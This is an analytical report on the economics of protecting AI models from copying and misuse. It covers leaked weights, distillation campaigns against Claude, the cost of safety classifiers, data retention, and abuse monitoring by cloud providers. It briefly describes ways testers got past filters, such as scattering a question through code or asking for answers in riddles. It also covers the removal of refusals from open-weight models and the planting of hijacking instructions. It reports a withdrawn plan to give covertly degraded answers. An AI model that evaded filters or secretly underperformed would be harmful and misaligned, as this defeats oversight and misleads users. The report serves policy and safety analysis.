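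Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had helped Mistral identify the customer. The watermark did not prevent the leak, and identifying the source could not make the files private again.

Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask for the files to be taken down. They were still there when VentureBeat published its story. Mistral may have had little left to protect. It had built the model from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already released, and Mensch said the company had made good progress since then.

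But the leaked model was good enough to compete with Mistral's own products. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in users' first tests, it equalled or beat Mixtral, the company's strongest open-weight model, and sometimes beat the more advanced Mistral Medium. A company without a successor nearly ready would have had more reason to fight the leak.

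### How long protection has to last

Computer games offer better measurements of what a leak costs at different times. Game publishers use Denuvo, a commercial product, to stop people from playing unpaid copies. William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise online's *Games*. He found that neither a game's price nor its user ratings explained how soon pirates broke its protection. TechSpot explains that he could therefore treat the timing as if it were random and estimate how much revenue a game lost when its protection failed early.

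When pirates broke Denuvo's copy protection quickly, games lost an average of about 20 percent of their total revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*. The loss shrank with each week the protection held and was close to zero after 12 weeks, because publishers make most of their sales soon after launch. Pirates took about five months to break half of the protections, according to Mein-MMO's *20 Percent*. Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, and TechSpot reports that large publishers such as Ubisoft and EA already remove it some months after launch.

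All 86 games had Denuvo, so the study compares games whose protection failed early with games whose protection lasted. It doesn't show what would happen to games whose publishers never bought protection. Those publishers may have expected to lose less to piracy.

AI models also lose their value quickly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (August 2026) reported that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. If other skills follow the same pattern, a licensed model may face a free substitute within months. Protection that lasts half a year could then save much of the revenue at risk. Licences with yearly payments bring in revenue over a longer period than game sales, so their protection would have to last longer.

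The 20 percent figure is less likely to apply to AI models. Piracy mostly deprives a game's publisher of sales to the people who play the pirated copies, whereas a rival can run a stolen AI model as a service and take many customers at once. But a business risks more by using stolen software than a teenager does by playing a pirated game. The first difference would increase losses and the second would reduce them, and no comparable study of AI models shows which effect is larger.

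It may also be in a developer's interest to stop protecting a model long before it is in the public's interest. When a publisher removes Denuvo from a game after three months, it puts nobody in danger. A developer that stopped protecting an old model would also save money, but fraudsters could keep using the model until they had a free tool that was just as good.

### Open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights wants people to copy them, perhaps to attract users to its other products, so it has almost no reason to pay for encryption, licence keys or tracing. It may still use the licence to reserve some uses for itself, as Mistral does with Codestral. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under a custom licence in July 2026 and also sells hosted access to it, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

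Safeguards against misuse are harder to keep in place. UK AISI warned in August 2025 that people can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models. One person can remove the refusals and publish the result, so other fraudsters don't need the skill to do it themselves. In July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reported a pilot test of closed and open-weight models by researchers concerned about terrorist misuse. The results were poor overall, and the open-weight models that others had modified in this way had almost no guardrails left.

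Refusal training still stops people who use the original version, including those who wouldn't look for a modified one. The developer can also, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a user who retrained the model would have to teach it that knowledge. The developer must do this work before it publishes the weights, because it can correct mistakes only in the next model.

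Developers still have a few reasons to invest in safeguards. The developer's name stays on the model, so a scandal can hurt its other products. Business buyers may also insist on some safeguards, and the law may require them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, expect that rules for the original developers will have to cover the risks from changes other people make to the models. The EU's AI Act already requires companies with the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and keep them secure. But Williams and colleagues also point out that a developer can't foresee every change, and that strict duties might lead it to restrict useful changes too.

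Such duties can restore the developer's incentive without making its safeguards work better. In the earlier example, a developer that had to bear all $100m of harm from misuse would spend $7.8m on safeguards and leave $2m of harm. If releasing the weights lowers b, the effect of each $1m spent, from 0.5 to 0.1, the developer would spend $23m and still leave $10m of harm.

### How open-weight safeguards compare

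Tests in 2026 found weak safeguards in several leading open-weight models, even before anyone had modified them. In July, UK AISI said that safeguards had barely hindered its recent tests of such models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a request. That month, it also tested Kimi K3 with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems. The testers compared it with closed US models whose outer safeguards they had switched off, but the public versions of those models have these safeguards.

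CAISI found mixed results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models in the comparison, and it helped develop cyberattacks. But it appeared to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, better than other Chinese open-weight models. It also seemed better at resisting hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions that a model follows against its user's wishes.

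This mixture would make sense if developers invested in safeguards mainly because of buyers. A company that uses a model for customer service suffers directly when an outsider hijacks it, so it has a reason to choose a more resistant model. But when a model refuses a dangerous biology question, most of the benefit goes to people who will never buy from the developer. However, one model is weak evidence for this explanation, and Z.ai may have found one kind of safeguard easier to build.

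Tests of the same model can also produce conflicting results. The security company F5 scores models on how well they resist jailbreaks and planted instructions, and its *Chinese open-weight AI models* gave GLM-5.2 only 46.58 in July 2026. Qwen3.5-397B, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 81.13, and Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, led with 93.08. F5 and CAISI used different tests, so two buyers who each relied on a different one could form opposite impressions of GLM-5.2. Qwen's high score shows that a developer can release weights and still invest in this kind of resistance. The score applies only to the version that Qwen's developer published, which most businesses would use but a determined fraudster would not.

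## Selling access from the developer's own servers

A developer that sells access from its own servers keeps the weights, receives every request and collects the whole price. All three strengthen its incentive to pay for safeguards. A new filter covers every customer at once because nobody else runs the model. If the filter saves a sale, no cloud company takes a commission. If a fraudster uses the model to write a convincing fake bank email, the developer had the chance to stop it and can't easily blame anyone else.

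The same staff and software can look for both copying and misuse. In its February 2026 post on distillation, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and ground its insights in real data. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. Only a company that receives all the traffic can spot this pattern. The clues that link these accounts, such as a shared payment method or synchronized requests, could also expose a fraud ring.

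### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

According to Anthropic, the three Chinese laboratories behind the 16 million exchanges used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the laboratories went through proxy services that resell access.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Clues that Anthropic used |
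|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Details of the requests, which led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Details that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Details of the requests and infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

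The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach alone. A limit on each account would therefore have done little, so Anthropic had to recognise which accounts belonged together. The proxy services made this harder. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. The networks also spread their traffic between Anthropic's own service and the cloud companies.

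Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign to copy its models while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copiers apparently want the best model available, so the leading developer has the most reason to prevent copying.

Only Anthropic holds the full logs behind these accusations. It expressed high confidence in its claims, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusations.

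Anthropic can count exchanges but can't observe how much they helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the gains from distillation as uneven. A laboratory without a full training process for a skill can improve very quickly with answers from the best model. But the newsletter considers most distillation fairly benign work, such as cleaning up existing data, which many models can do. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict AI models.

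### Other complaints, and the critics

On 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic complained, OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also told the committee that Chinese companies relied on networks of unauthorised resellers to evade its controls. Google reported on the same day that one campaign had sent its Gemini model over 100,000 prompts to try to copy the model's reasoning in languages other than English.

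Critics answered that these developers had also trained their models on other people's work without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own and got no reply before publication.

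Other critics thought Anthropic was seeking a commercial advantage by using the accusations to encourage tighter American regulation of its Chinese rivals. Anthropic's post did argue that the campaigns strengthened the case for export controls on chips, and the complaints have also contributed to proposals for laws against distillation.

The charge of self-interest matters more than the charge of hypocrisy, which doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place. A developer that would gain from restrictions on its rivals has an incentive to exaggerate the danger. That is a reason to trust Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges more than its predictions about national security.

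### The defences of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90 to 99 percent fewer of Claude's reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Claude writes these tokens as it works through a problem, before it answers. Distillers value them more than the answers because a model trained on them can learn the method as well as the result.

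The defences have three parts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, so that one account can't easily use another's. A two-stage automated classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic also bans persistent abusers, caps their usage or charges them for blocked requests. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

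Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the estimate rests on Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques. The estimate covers only reasoning, so a copier who saves Claude's final answers may be no worse off. Anthropic also can't count what it loses to distillers it hasn't recognised.

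Rival developers can buy logs of old conversations from other services that use Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Genuine users had those conversations, so a filter that looks for suspicious requests to Anthropic's servers would not detect this kind of copying. The logs will presumably become more valuable if direct extraction becomes harder.

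The defences would protect Anthropic's sales mainly by slowing the improvement of rival models. A count of extracted tokens can't show whether this has happened, and the defences are too recent for their effect to show clearly in rivals' products.

### Metered prices

Anthropic earned about $3.8bn in 2025 from customers who paid by usage and $789m from subscriptions, according to Reuters. Usage-based sales therefore made up about 83 percent of its revenue across all channels, and Anthropic expects them to remain the substantial majority.

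A developer that charges by usage earns money even from customers who are copying its model, so blocking one costs it revenue. The amount gives an idea of how strong the temptation is to let the copying continue. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). If each of the 16 million exchanges had used 2,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, an exchange would have cost about 14 cents at these prices, and all of them together about $2.2m.

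If half of that went on computing, the developer would have made a profit of $1.1m. It should sell to the copier only if it expects the new rival to reduce its profit by less than that. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6bn. At the same profit margin, a rival that took 0.1 percent of those sales for one year would cost the company about $2.3m in profit. On these assumptions, blocking the copier is the better choice.

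Deciding whether to turn away a copier is harder if the copier can get equally good answers elsewhere. A developer that refuses then loses the sale and still has to compete with the copier a few months later. Each developer would be better off if all of them refused, but each is tempted to make the sale. Anthropic says it shares technical clues about copiers with other laboratories and cloud companies. Such sharing eases the problem because a copier who loses one supplier is then less likely to find another.

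Anthropic gave up sales in 2026, but a company of its size could afford to. It acknowledged turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At Fable 5.2's prices, a trillion tokens would bring in between $8m and $40m, depending on how many of them the model wrote. Five trillion would bring in at most $200m, or about 1.2 percent of the $16.8bn that Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. Cheaper models would have brought in less.

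Metered pricing gives developers a weaker reason to prevent misuse, because a fraudster who generates fake bank emails is also a paying customer and the developer bears only part of the harm.

### Flat fees and the grey market

A developer that charges a flat fee rather than charging per request saves money by stopping heavy users, because their extra requests add computing costs but no revenue. It usually sets the fee expecting most subscribers to use far less than their allowance.

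Resellers profit by selling the part of a subscription's allowance that would otherwise go unused. Suppose a $200 subscription allows use that would cost $2,000 at metered prices. A reseller who buys the subscription and sells the whole allowance at 15 percent of the metered price collects $300. If computing costs the developer half the metered price, it spends $1,000 to serve a subscription that brings in $200.

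Developers in China can reportedly buy Claude tokens on a gray market for as little as 10 percent of the usual price, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises a report by the think tank ChinaTalk. The sellers split subscriptions among several users, resell unused quotas, collect free credits and exploit discounts for students or companies. Some pay with stolen credit cards. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and some of its claims remain unverified.

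Many of these buyers are in mainland China, where Anthropic doesn't sell, so their use takes up Anthropic's computing capacity without reducing its sales. But the proxy services also record users' requests and Claude's answers and sell the logs as training data, so cheap resale can lead to copying of the model even when no buyer of access intends it.

Some proxies also seem to secretly substitute cheaper models. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested a model that a proxy sold as "Gemini-2.5". It scored 37 percent on a set of medical questions, while Gemini-2.5 scored about 84 percent through Google's own service. Substitution hurts the developer if customers blame it for the poor answers.

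Identity checks make this trade more expensive but don't end it, because separate businesses supply phone numbers that pass sign-up checks, create false credentials or pay people for their biometric data. Anthropic tightened its verification of education, security research and start-up accounts, which proxy networks had exploited most often. Genuine students and small companies must now prove more about themselves to get the same discount.

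In October 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI added credits for metered use to their more expensive subscriptions. Willison reports that customers who pay $100, $200 or $500 a month receive the same amount in credits, which expire. A cap on the credits limits what any one account can cost the developer. The credits also give resellers something new to sell, because many subscribers will have credits they don't need.

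Flat fees give developers little reason to look for low-volume misuse. A fraudster who pays $100 a month and asks for a few dozen emails costs almost nothing to serve and is more profitable than an honest programmer who uses the model all day. A developer that searches only for unprofitable subscribers will miss the fraudster.

### What filters cost

Filters have become much cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system that guarded Claude with two smaller models, one to check requests and one to check answers. The system added 23.7 percent to computing costs and, in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, raised the share that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

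Testers then found ways around this design. Some scattered a dangerous question through a long piece of computer code and had the model put it back together. Others had the model answer in riddles or code words, which looked harmless to a filter that saw only the answer. In response, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a filter that reads each answer together with the request (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). It was harder to fool but cost about 50 percent more.

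They reduced the compute needed in two steps. First, a small filter screened all the traffic and passed only about 10 percent of it to a larger one. Second, they replaced the small filter with a simple calculation on numbers the model had already produced while writing its answer, which takes almost no extra compute. The final system used 40 times less compute than the filter they had started from and flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it and found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions in the test.

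If the older system in their comparison added as much computing as the 2025 system, the new one adds only about 1 percent. This estimate is rough because the researchers used different models. Amodei's figure of close to 5 percent for some models falls between those for the 2025 system and the new one.

Cheaper filters can change whether a developer spends on safeguards, as well as how much. The developer in the earlier illustration that bore 2 percent of a $100m harm spent nothing, because $1m of safeguards would have reduced the harm too little to be worth buying. If better engineering made filters five times cheaper, so that b rose from 0.5 to 2.5, the same developer would spend about $0.6m and the harm would fall to $20m, without any change in the law or in the developer's motives.

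The low figures apply to filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few honest customers ask about. Hacking is harder to filter because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with strict filters because the underlying model was very good at hacking. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" made the service switch to a weaker model. Anthropic corrected that error within days.

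False alarms also cost customers money. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when they come from legitimate users and produce no answer. Anthropic says its distillation filter has a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent, but a customer that sends a million legitimate requests a month could still have up to 1,000 blocked and pay for some of them. Some customers also had to rewrite software to fit the new limits on reasoning data. Charging for blocked requests deters attackers but slightly weakens Anthropic's incentive to reduce false alarms, because it no longer loses the whole sale when it blocks a legitimate request.

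Secret safeguards avoid some of these complaints until customers learn about them. Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to give subtly worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at building advanced language models, without telling the user. Researchers objected that this would spoil tests of the model and leave them unable to trust any answer. The next day, Anthropic announced that it would openly pass such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). A hidden safeguard works better against a copier, who can't tell that the data is bad, but it also makes honest customers trust the developer less.

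### Data that customers don't want to share

Filters that read one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many. So when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 in June 2026, it decided to keep all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic predicted the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", particularly if competitors didn't do the same.

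Competitors didn't adopt Anthropic's data retention rule. Business customers objected to it, and in August OpenAI announced that it would store nothing for eligible customers of its most advanced models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists the rule among the reasons why Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45 percent in the third quarter. He also mentions disappointing models, a strong rival from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip, so the amount of revenue lost to the rule alone is unknown.

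In November, Anthropic began replacing the rule with a system it had developed with more than 100 customers. Customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds signs of an attack, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but only the customer can read the conversations and decide what to do.

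Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* adds that Anthropic won't charge for the system. Customers pay only for storage, which Anthropic expects to cost them very little. The larger drawback is that Anthropic knows less about possible misuse. The system should work well when an outsider hijacks an honest company's account, because the company wants to stop the attack. If the customer is the attacker, the alert warns the attacker, and Anthropic must decide without seeing the evidence whether to close the account.

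OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide customers' prompts and the model's answers from OpenAI even while its models process them. OpenAI could still bill customers and check their identity, but its staff could no longer read suspicious requests, so hosted access would lose part of its advantage over handing out the weights.

### The pause on new models

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve the classifiers that filter misuse. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic separately postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is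 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The pause probably costs far more than the filters. Anthropic's revenue was $5.6bn a month in the third quarter. If a new model would have raised sales by 5 percent, each month of delay would cost about $280m. Anthropic can bear this partly because it keeps selling its existing models.

Staff time adds to the cost of preventing misuse. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Some of them will protect the model weights from theft, so not all of their cost counts toward preventing misuse.

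*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that they rose 8 percent to $99. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because it covers one day's trading less than two weeks after the shares were first sold to the public. Investors may also have hoped that rivals would slow down.

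Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can spread good practices. When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then took more interest in it. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the dispute over data retention, however, competition weakened a safeguard. OpenAI offered customers more privacy, and Anthropic softened its rule within months. Recruits may reward a safeguard that doesn't burden them, but customers have a reason to leave if a safeguard requires them to hand over their data.

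### Whether protection against copying reduces misuse

The earlier illustration assumed that a shared tool works equally well against copying and misuse, and some defences in 2026 come close to this. Proxy networks hide who is using a model, so when Anthropic closes their accounts, fraudsters as well as copiers lose a way to hide. The Tribune gives an example from Anthropic's October post, in which someone routed requests for Moonshot's Kimi models to Claude. One of those requests, which Anthropic linked to China's army, asked for analysis of surveillance camera footage.

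Charging for blocked requests may also discourage misuse, because breaking a filter usually takes many attempts. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, finding each serious weakness in the two-stage filter took about 114,000 requests. At 5 cents a request, roughly the price of 6,000 input tokens on Fable 5.2, one weakness would cost about $5,700 to find. That would deter a hobbyist but not a government or a large criminal group.

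Other defences do almost nothing about misuse. Hiding Claude's reasoning doesn't hinder a fraudster who only wants the finished scam email. Sending questions about building language models to a weaker version of Claude mainly protects Anthropic from competitors.

Anthropic's main argument is that models built through unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so slowing distillation also slows the spread of dangerous abilities. Its example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which CAISI rated the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks up to that point. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of extracting hacking skills from American models to build it. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

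The example only partly supports the argument. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much weaker GLM-5.3 would have been without American models' answers, and open-weight models were already only months behind closed ones in hacking. Better defences would probably only delay a model like this. A delay can still be valuable, because companies can use the extra months to fix the flaws that such a model would find. But this benefit goes mostly to people outside Anthropic, so it doesn't give Anthropic any more reason to pay for the defences.

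Progress in preventing copying also doesn't automatically help prevent misuse. In October, Anthropic said its safeguards against distillation were about as robust as its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Seven weeks later, it was holding back new models because its misuse filters weren't ready.

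## Selling through cloud companies

A business that already rents servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can add Claude to the same bill. The cloud company then knows the customer and keeps a fee, and Anthropic may never see a request. If an employee of that business uses Claude to write a fraudulent bank email, the cloud company knows which customer to contact, but the public will probably blame Anthropic because the model carries its name. If a rival trains a model on Claude's answers, Anthropic bears most of the financial loss.

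### How much the cloud companies keep

Anthropic published its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public. The share of its revenue from sales through cloud companies rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In 2025 the share was 47 percent, or $2.16bn. Reuters put the fees on those sales at about $351m, or about 16 cents per dollar.

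The rate for 2026 looks much higher. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3bn, so cloud sales came to about $7.8bn. Its fees to "channel partners" rose by $2.7bn from the first half of 2025, when it spent only $120m on sales, marketing and partnerships altogether. The fees for the first half of 2026 were therefore between $2.7bn and about $2.8bn. If the cloud companies received all of these fees, they kept 35 or 36 cents of each dollar of cloud sales.

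Cloud providers may not have received all of the $2.7 billion that Anthropic spent on channel partners. Hindustan Times writes that the group "includes the cloud providers", but Anthropic also works with consulting firms that help businesses adopt Claude. Haranas (2026) asked Anthropic for specifics for *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* and got no reply before publication. He also writes that the sales and marketing total excludes cloud providers, but the cloud spending he describes is what Anthropic pays for computing.

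The cloud companies' rate could have stayed at 16 cents only if other partners received about $1.4bn in six months, which seems unlikely. Anthropic's programme for consulting firms had an initial budget of $100m for all of 2026. Even if Anthropic had spent all of that in the first half and counted it as fees, the cloud companies' rate would still be about 33 cents.

Part of the fee may also pay for computing. Haranas quotes Anthropic's warning that these expenses can change with its partners' terms and "the cost to deliver our intelligence service". A cloud company that runs Claude on its own machines could deduct that cost before passing the money on to Anthropic. But Anthropic lists infrastructure costs for customers who buy through partners under a separate heading, so at least some of the computing is not in the fee. The rate has probably risen considerably since 2025, though outsiders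 cannot say by how much.

| Period | Cloud share of revenue | Sales through clouds | Fees | Fee per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 32% | About $120m | $1m to $10m | 1 to 8 cents |
| 2025 | 47% | $2.16bn | About $351m | About 16 cents |
| First half of 2026 | 48% | About $7.8bn | At most $2.8bn | At most 36 cents |

The 2024 row is the least certain. The 32 percent figure comes from 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of the Reuters report. Anthropic's own figures imply fees of about $10m that year, because fees rose by $341m to $351m in 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* cites a report by The Information that put them at $1.3m. Either way, the rate was lower when cloud sales were small.

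As the earlier formula showed, a commission weakens the developer's reason to protect its sales, and the effect is larger when measured in profit than in revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If cloud customers cost as much to serve as others and the fee is an additional expense, losing a $1 direct sale costs Anthropic 85 cents of profit. Losing a $1 cloud sale costs it 69 cents at the 2025 commission rate, or 50 cents at a 35 percent rate, which is 41 percent less than for the direct sale. The gap is smaller if the fee already covers some of the computing.

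### What copying costs the cloud company

The cloud company also loses money when a customer leaves Claude for a cheap copy, but how much depends on where the customer goes. It loses its commission if the customer stops buying AI from it altogether. If the customer switches to another model on the same service, the cloud company still collects a commission, or keeps the whole price if the model is its own.

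Amazon and Google have a second stake in Anthropic's sales because they own part of the company. A Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times put Amazon's economic stake at roughly 9 percent and Google's at 6.6 percent or more. At the 2025 fee rate, losing a $1 cloud sale costs Anthropic 69 cents of profit, and Amazon's share of that loss is about 6 cents. If the customer leaves AWS entirely, Amazon also loses up to 16 cents in commission. Amazon loses only the 6 cents if the customer moves to a similar model on Bedrock, and it probably gains if the customer moves to a model that Amazon built.

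Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies are its "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warned that they can see its prices and commercial terms. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also fears they could favour their own products in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing. A cloud company is therefore best placed to notice copying through its own accounts but has less to lose from it than Anthropic does, though this doesn't mean it would let someone copy Claude.

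### When each company waits for the other

Anthropic's checks on customers vary by channel, as the company warns, because the channel affects who holds the account and who sets the rules for proving identity. On its own service, Anthropic can set those rules. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* expects such checks to make it easier to link activity to a particular user and to deter hackers, though some users may leave rather than prove their identity. When a cloud company sells the same model, the account usually belongs to a business, and the cloud company decides what that business has to prove. Anthropic and the cloud company may not know which employee, or which of the business's own customers, typed the request for the bank email.

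The developer and the cloud company could each pay for better checks, but each has some reason to leave them to the other. Suppose that a tool costs $1m and would prevent $1.5m of sales from being lost to copying, and that the cloud company keeps 35 percent of sales. The tool would save the developer $0.98m and the cloud company $0.53m. Neither would buy it alone, although together they would gain $0.5m. If the cloud company kept 16 percent instead, the developer would save $1.26m and would buy the tool itself.

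A developer and a cloud company may both delay buying a tool that is clearly worth its price. If the tool prevented $4m of lost sales, the developer would save $2.6m and the cloud company $1.4m. Both amounts exceed the price, but each company would gain more if the other paid. A developer that can't see the cloud company's logs may also assume that someone there is watching for fraud, while the cloud company may assume that the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

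AWS and Anthropic also lose different things when they turn a customer away. A business that uses Claude through AWS may rent storage and servers there too, so AWS risks losing more than its commission on Claude if it wrongly accuses that business. Anthropic has had more demand than its computers could meet, according to Tom's Hardware, so it can sell the freed capacity to someone else and loses little revenue by refusing a suspicious customer.

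### How AWS, Google and Microsoft monitor abuse

AWS changed its approach twice in 2026. At the start of June, its published rules described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated. No staff read customers' requests, and AWS did not store them. AWS could share "classifier metrics", the results of the automated checks, with a model's developer. Anthropic could therefore learn, at best, that the checks had flagged something, but not what the customer had asked.

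A few days later, Anthropic required AWS customers to share their prompts with the company to use Claude Fable 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) collected the objections. One user called the rule "a deal breaker" and guessed that many German and European companies would agree. Another user, who handles health data, pointed out that US rules require a special contract with any company that receives such data. The user had one with AWS and wondered whether Anthropic would offer one through Bedrock.

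According to AWS, its own staff now do the reviewing, but only for models whose developers require it. This gives developers an unusual reason to ask for more protection, because AWS presumably pays the reviewers. But developers can't see how carefully the reviewers work.

Eligible customers can ask AWS not to store any of their data from OpenAI's models. Customers that qualify for Anthropic's new monitoring system can do the same for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but only until 31 December 2026.

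Google gives developers a closer view of usage by letting their own tools search Google Cloud's logs for their most advanced models. Anthropic can therefore see a pattern such as thousands of near-identical requests even when Google runs the model and bills the customer.

Microsoft reviews abuse of the models it sells as its own service, and its reviewers need a team manager's approval each time they want to read flagged prompts. Microsoft says these reviewers must be in Europe for customers whose service runs there. Customers can apply to turn off this human review, although Microsoft may set stricter conditions for its most advanced models. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

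| Model and service | Who checks flagged use | What the developer can see | What customers can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | AWS's software and staff | No customer content | Storage, for eligible customers until the end of 2026 |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS's software | No customer content | Storage, for eligible customers |
| Other developers' most advanced models on Google Cloud | Google's and the developer's software | What its own tools find in the logs | For Fable 5, not the sharing of data with Anthropic |
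| OpenAI's models sold by Microsoft | Microsoft's software and staff | No access to prompts for human review | Human review, if Microsoft approves |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Whatever its safety systems flag | Depends on Anthropic's terms |

Large companies with account managers and lawyers can escape review most easily, and they are probably the customers least likely to be fraudsters. But a thief who takes over such a company's account also gets its exemption. Microsoft still notifies customers of suspected abuse when no human reviews the content, and it advises them to be ready to respond if they want to avoid an interruption.

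### What the cloud company adds

A cloud company can know things about a customer that no filter can detect from a prompt. AWS gives the example of police analysts who review threatening messages. A cloud company that has billed a police force for years has good evidence of who is asking, so it could allow the analysts' request but question the same request from a week-old account.

Losing a business account is also more disruptive than losing a throwaway subscription. AWS can suspend accounts, which is a serious threat to a firm that has built its product on Bedrock but matters little to a proxy network with thousands of spare accounts. The networks that copied Claude for Chinese laboratories routed some of their traffic through cloud companies.

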